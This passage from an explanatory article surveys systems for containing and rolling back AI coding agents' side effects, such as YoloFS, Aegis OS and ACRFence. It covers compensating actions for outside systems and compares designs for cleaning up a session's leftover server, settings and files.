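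Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of user interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that accepting more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

YoloFS does not stop a leftover server or cancel a network request. It keeps a history of the steps the agent reversed, which is useful to an examiner, but rejecting a session's changes deletes the stored files and the journal that lists them. A user who wants to examine a suspicious session after rejecting it needs to copy both first.

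*Aegis OS* (2026) uses private copies to keep several agents from overwriting each other's work. When an agent submits a changed file, the system compares the version the agent started from, the current version and the agent's version. If two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole submission. It can also run a check, such as compiling the code, before changing the real files. Reading all three versions of every file in a 1,000-file project took 542 milliseconds.

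### Changes in outside systems

Deleting a machine or restoring a snapshot has no effect on an email, a payment or a database row held elsewhere. Similarly, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that restoring a local file does not prove that a disclosure has been undone. The usual substitute for rollback is a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) records whether an action can be reversed but does not reverse it, because a compensating action needs separate permission. This is sensible because a mistaken refund creates a new problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

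Restoring a session can even cause new effects outside it. If an agent pays an invoice and someone then restores a snapshot from before the payment, the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this by keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, so the protection depends partly on the model's judgement. If the call repeats an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the call again. If the amount or recipient differs, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.

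Actions on outside systems can be held and checked before they take effect, which avoids having to reverse mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which this reduced irreversible mistakes. This works for an email that can wait an hour, but is less useful when the agent needs the outside system's answer before it can continue.

### What would have helped on Tuesday

The table shows how the main designs would handle Monday's leftovers, assuming the container has its own home directory and shares only the project directory with the host.

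| Design | Server | Log in `/tmp` | Changed setting | Saved prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the control group when the session ends | Stops | Stays | Stays | Stay |
| Register | Listed | Listed if entered | Listed if entered | Listed if entered |
| New container for each session | Gone | Gone | Gone | Stay |
| File changes held for approval | Keeps running | Shown for review | Shown for review | Shown for review |

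Killing the control group would have let Tuesday's agent see its new layout at once, but the old prices would still have puzzled it. A new container would have removed both the server and the changed setting, so the supplier would have started refusing requests again. The agent would have known from the two register entries to replace the server and keep the setting until the preview was finished.
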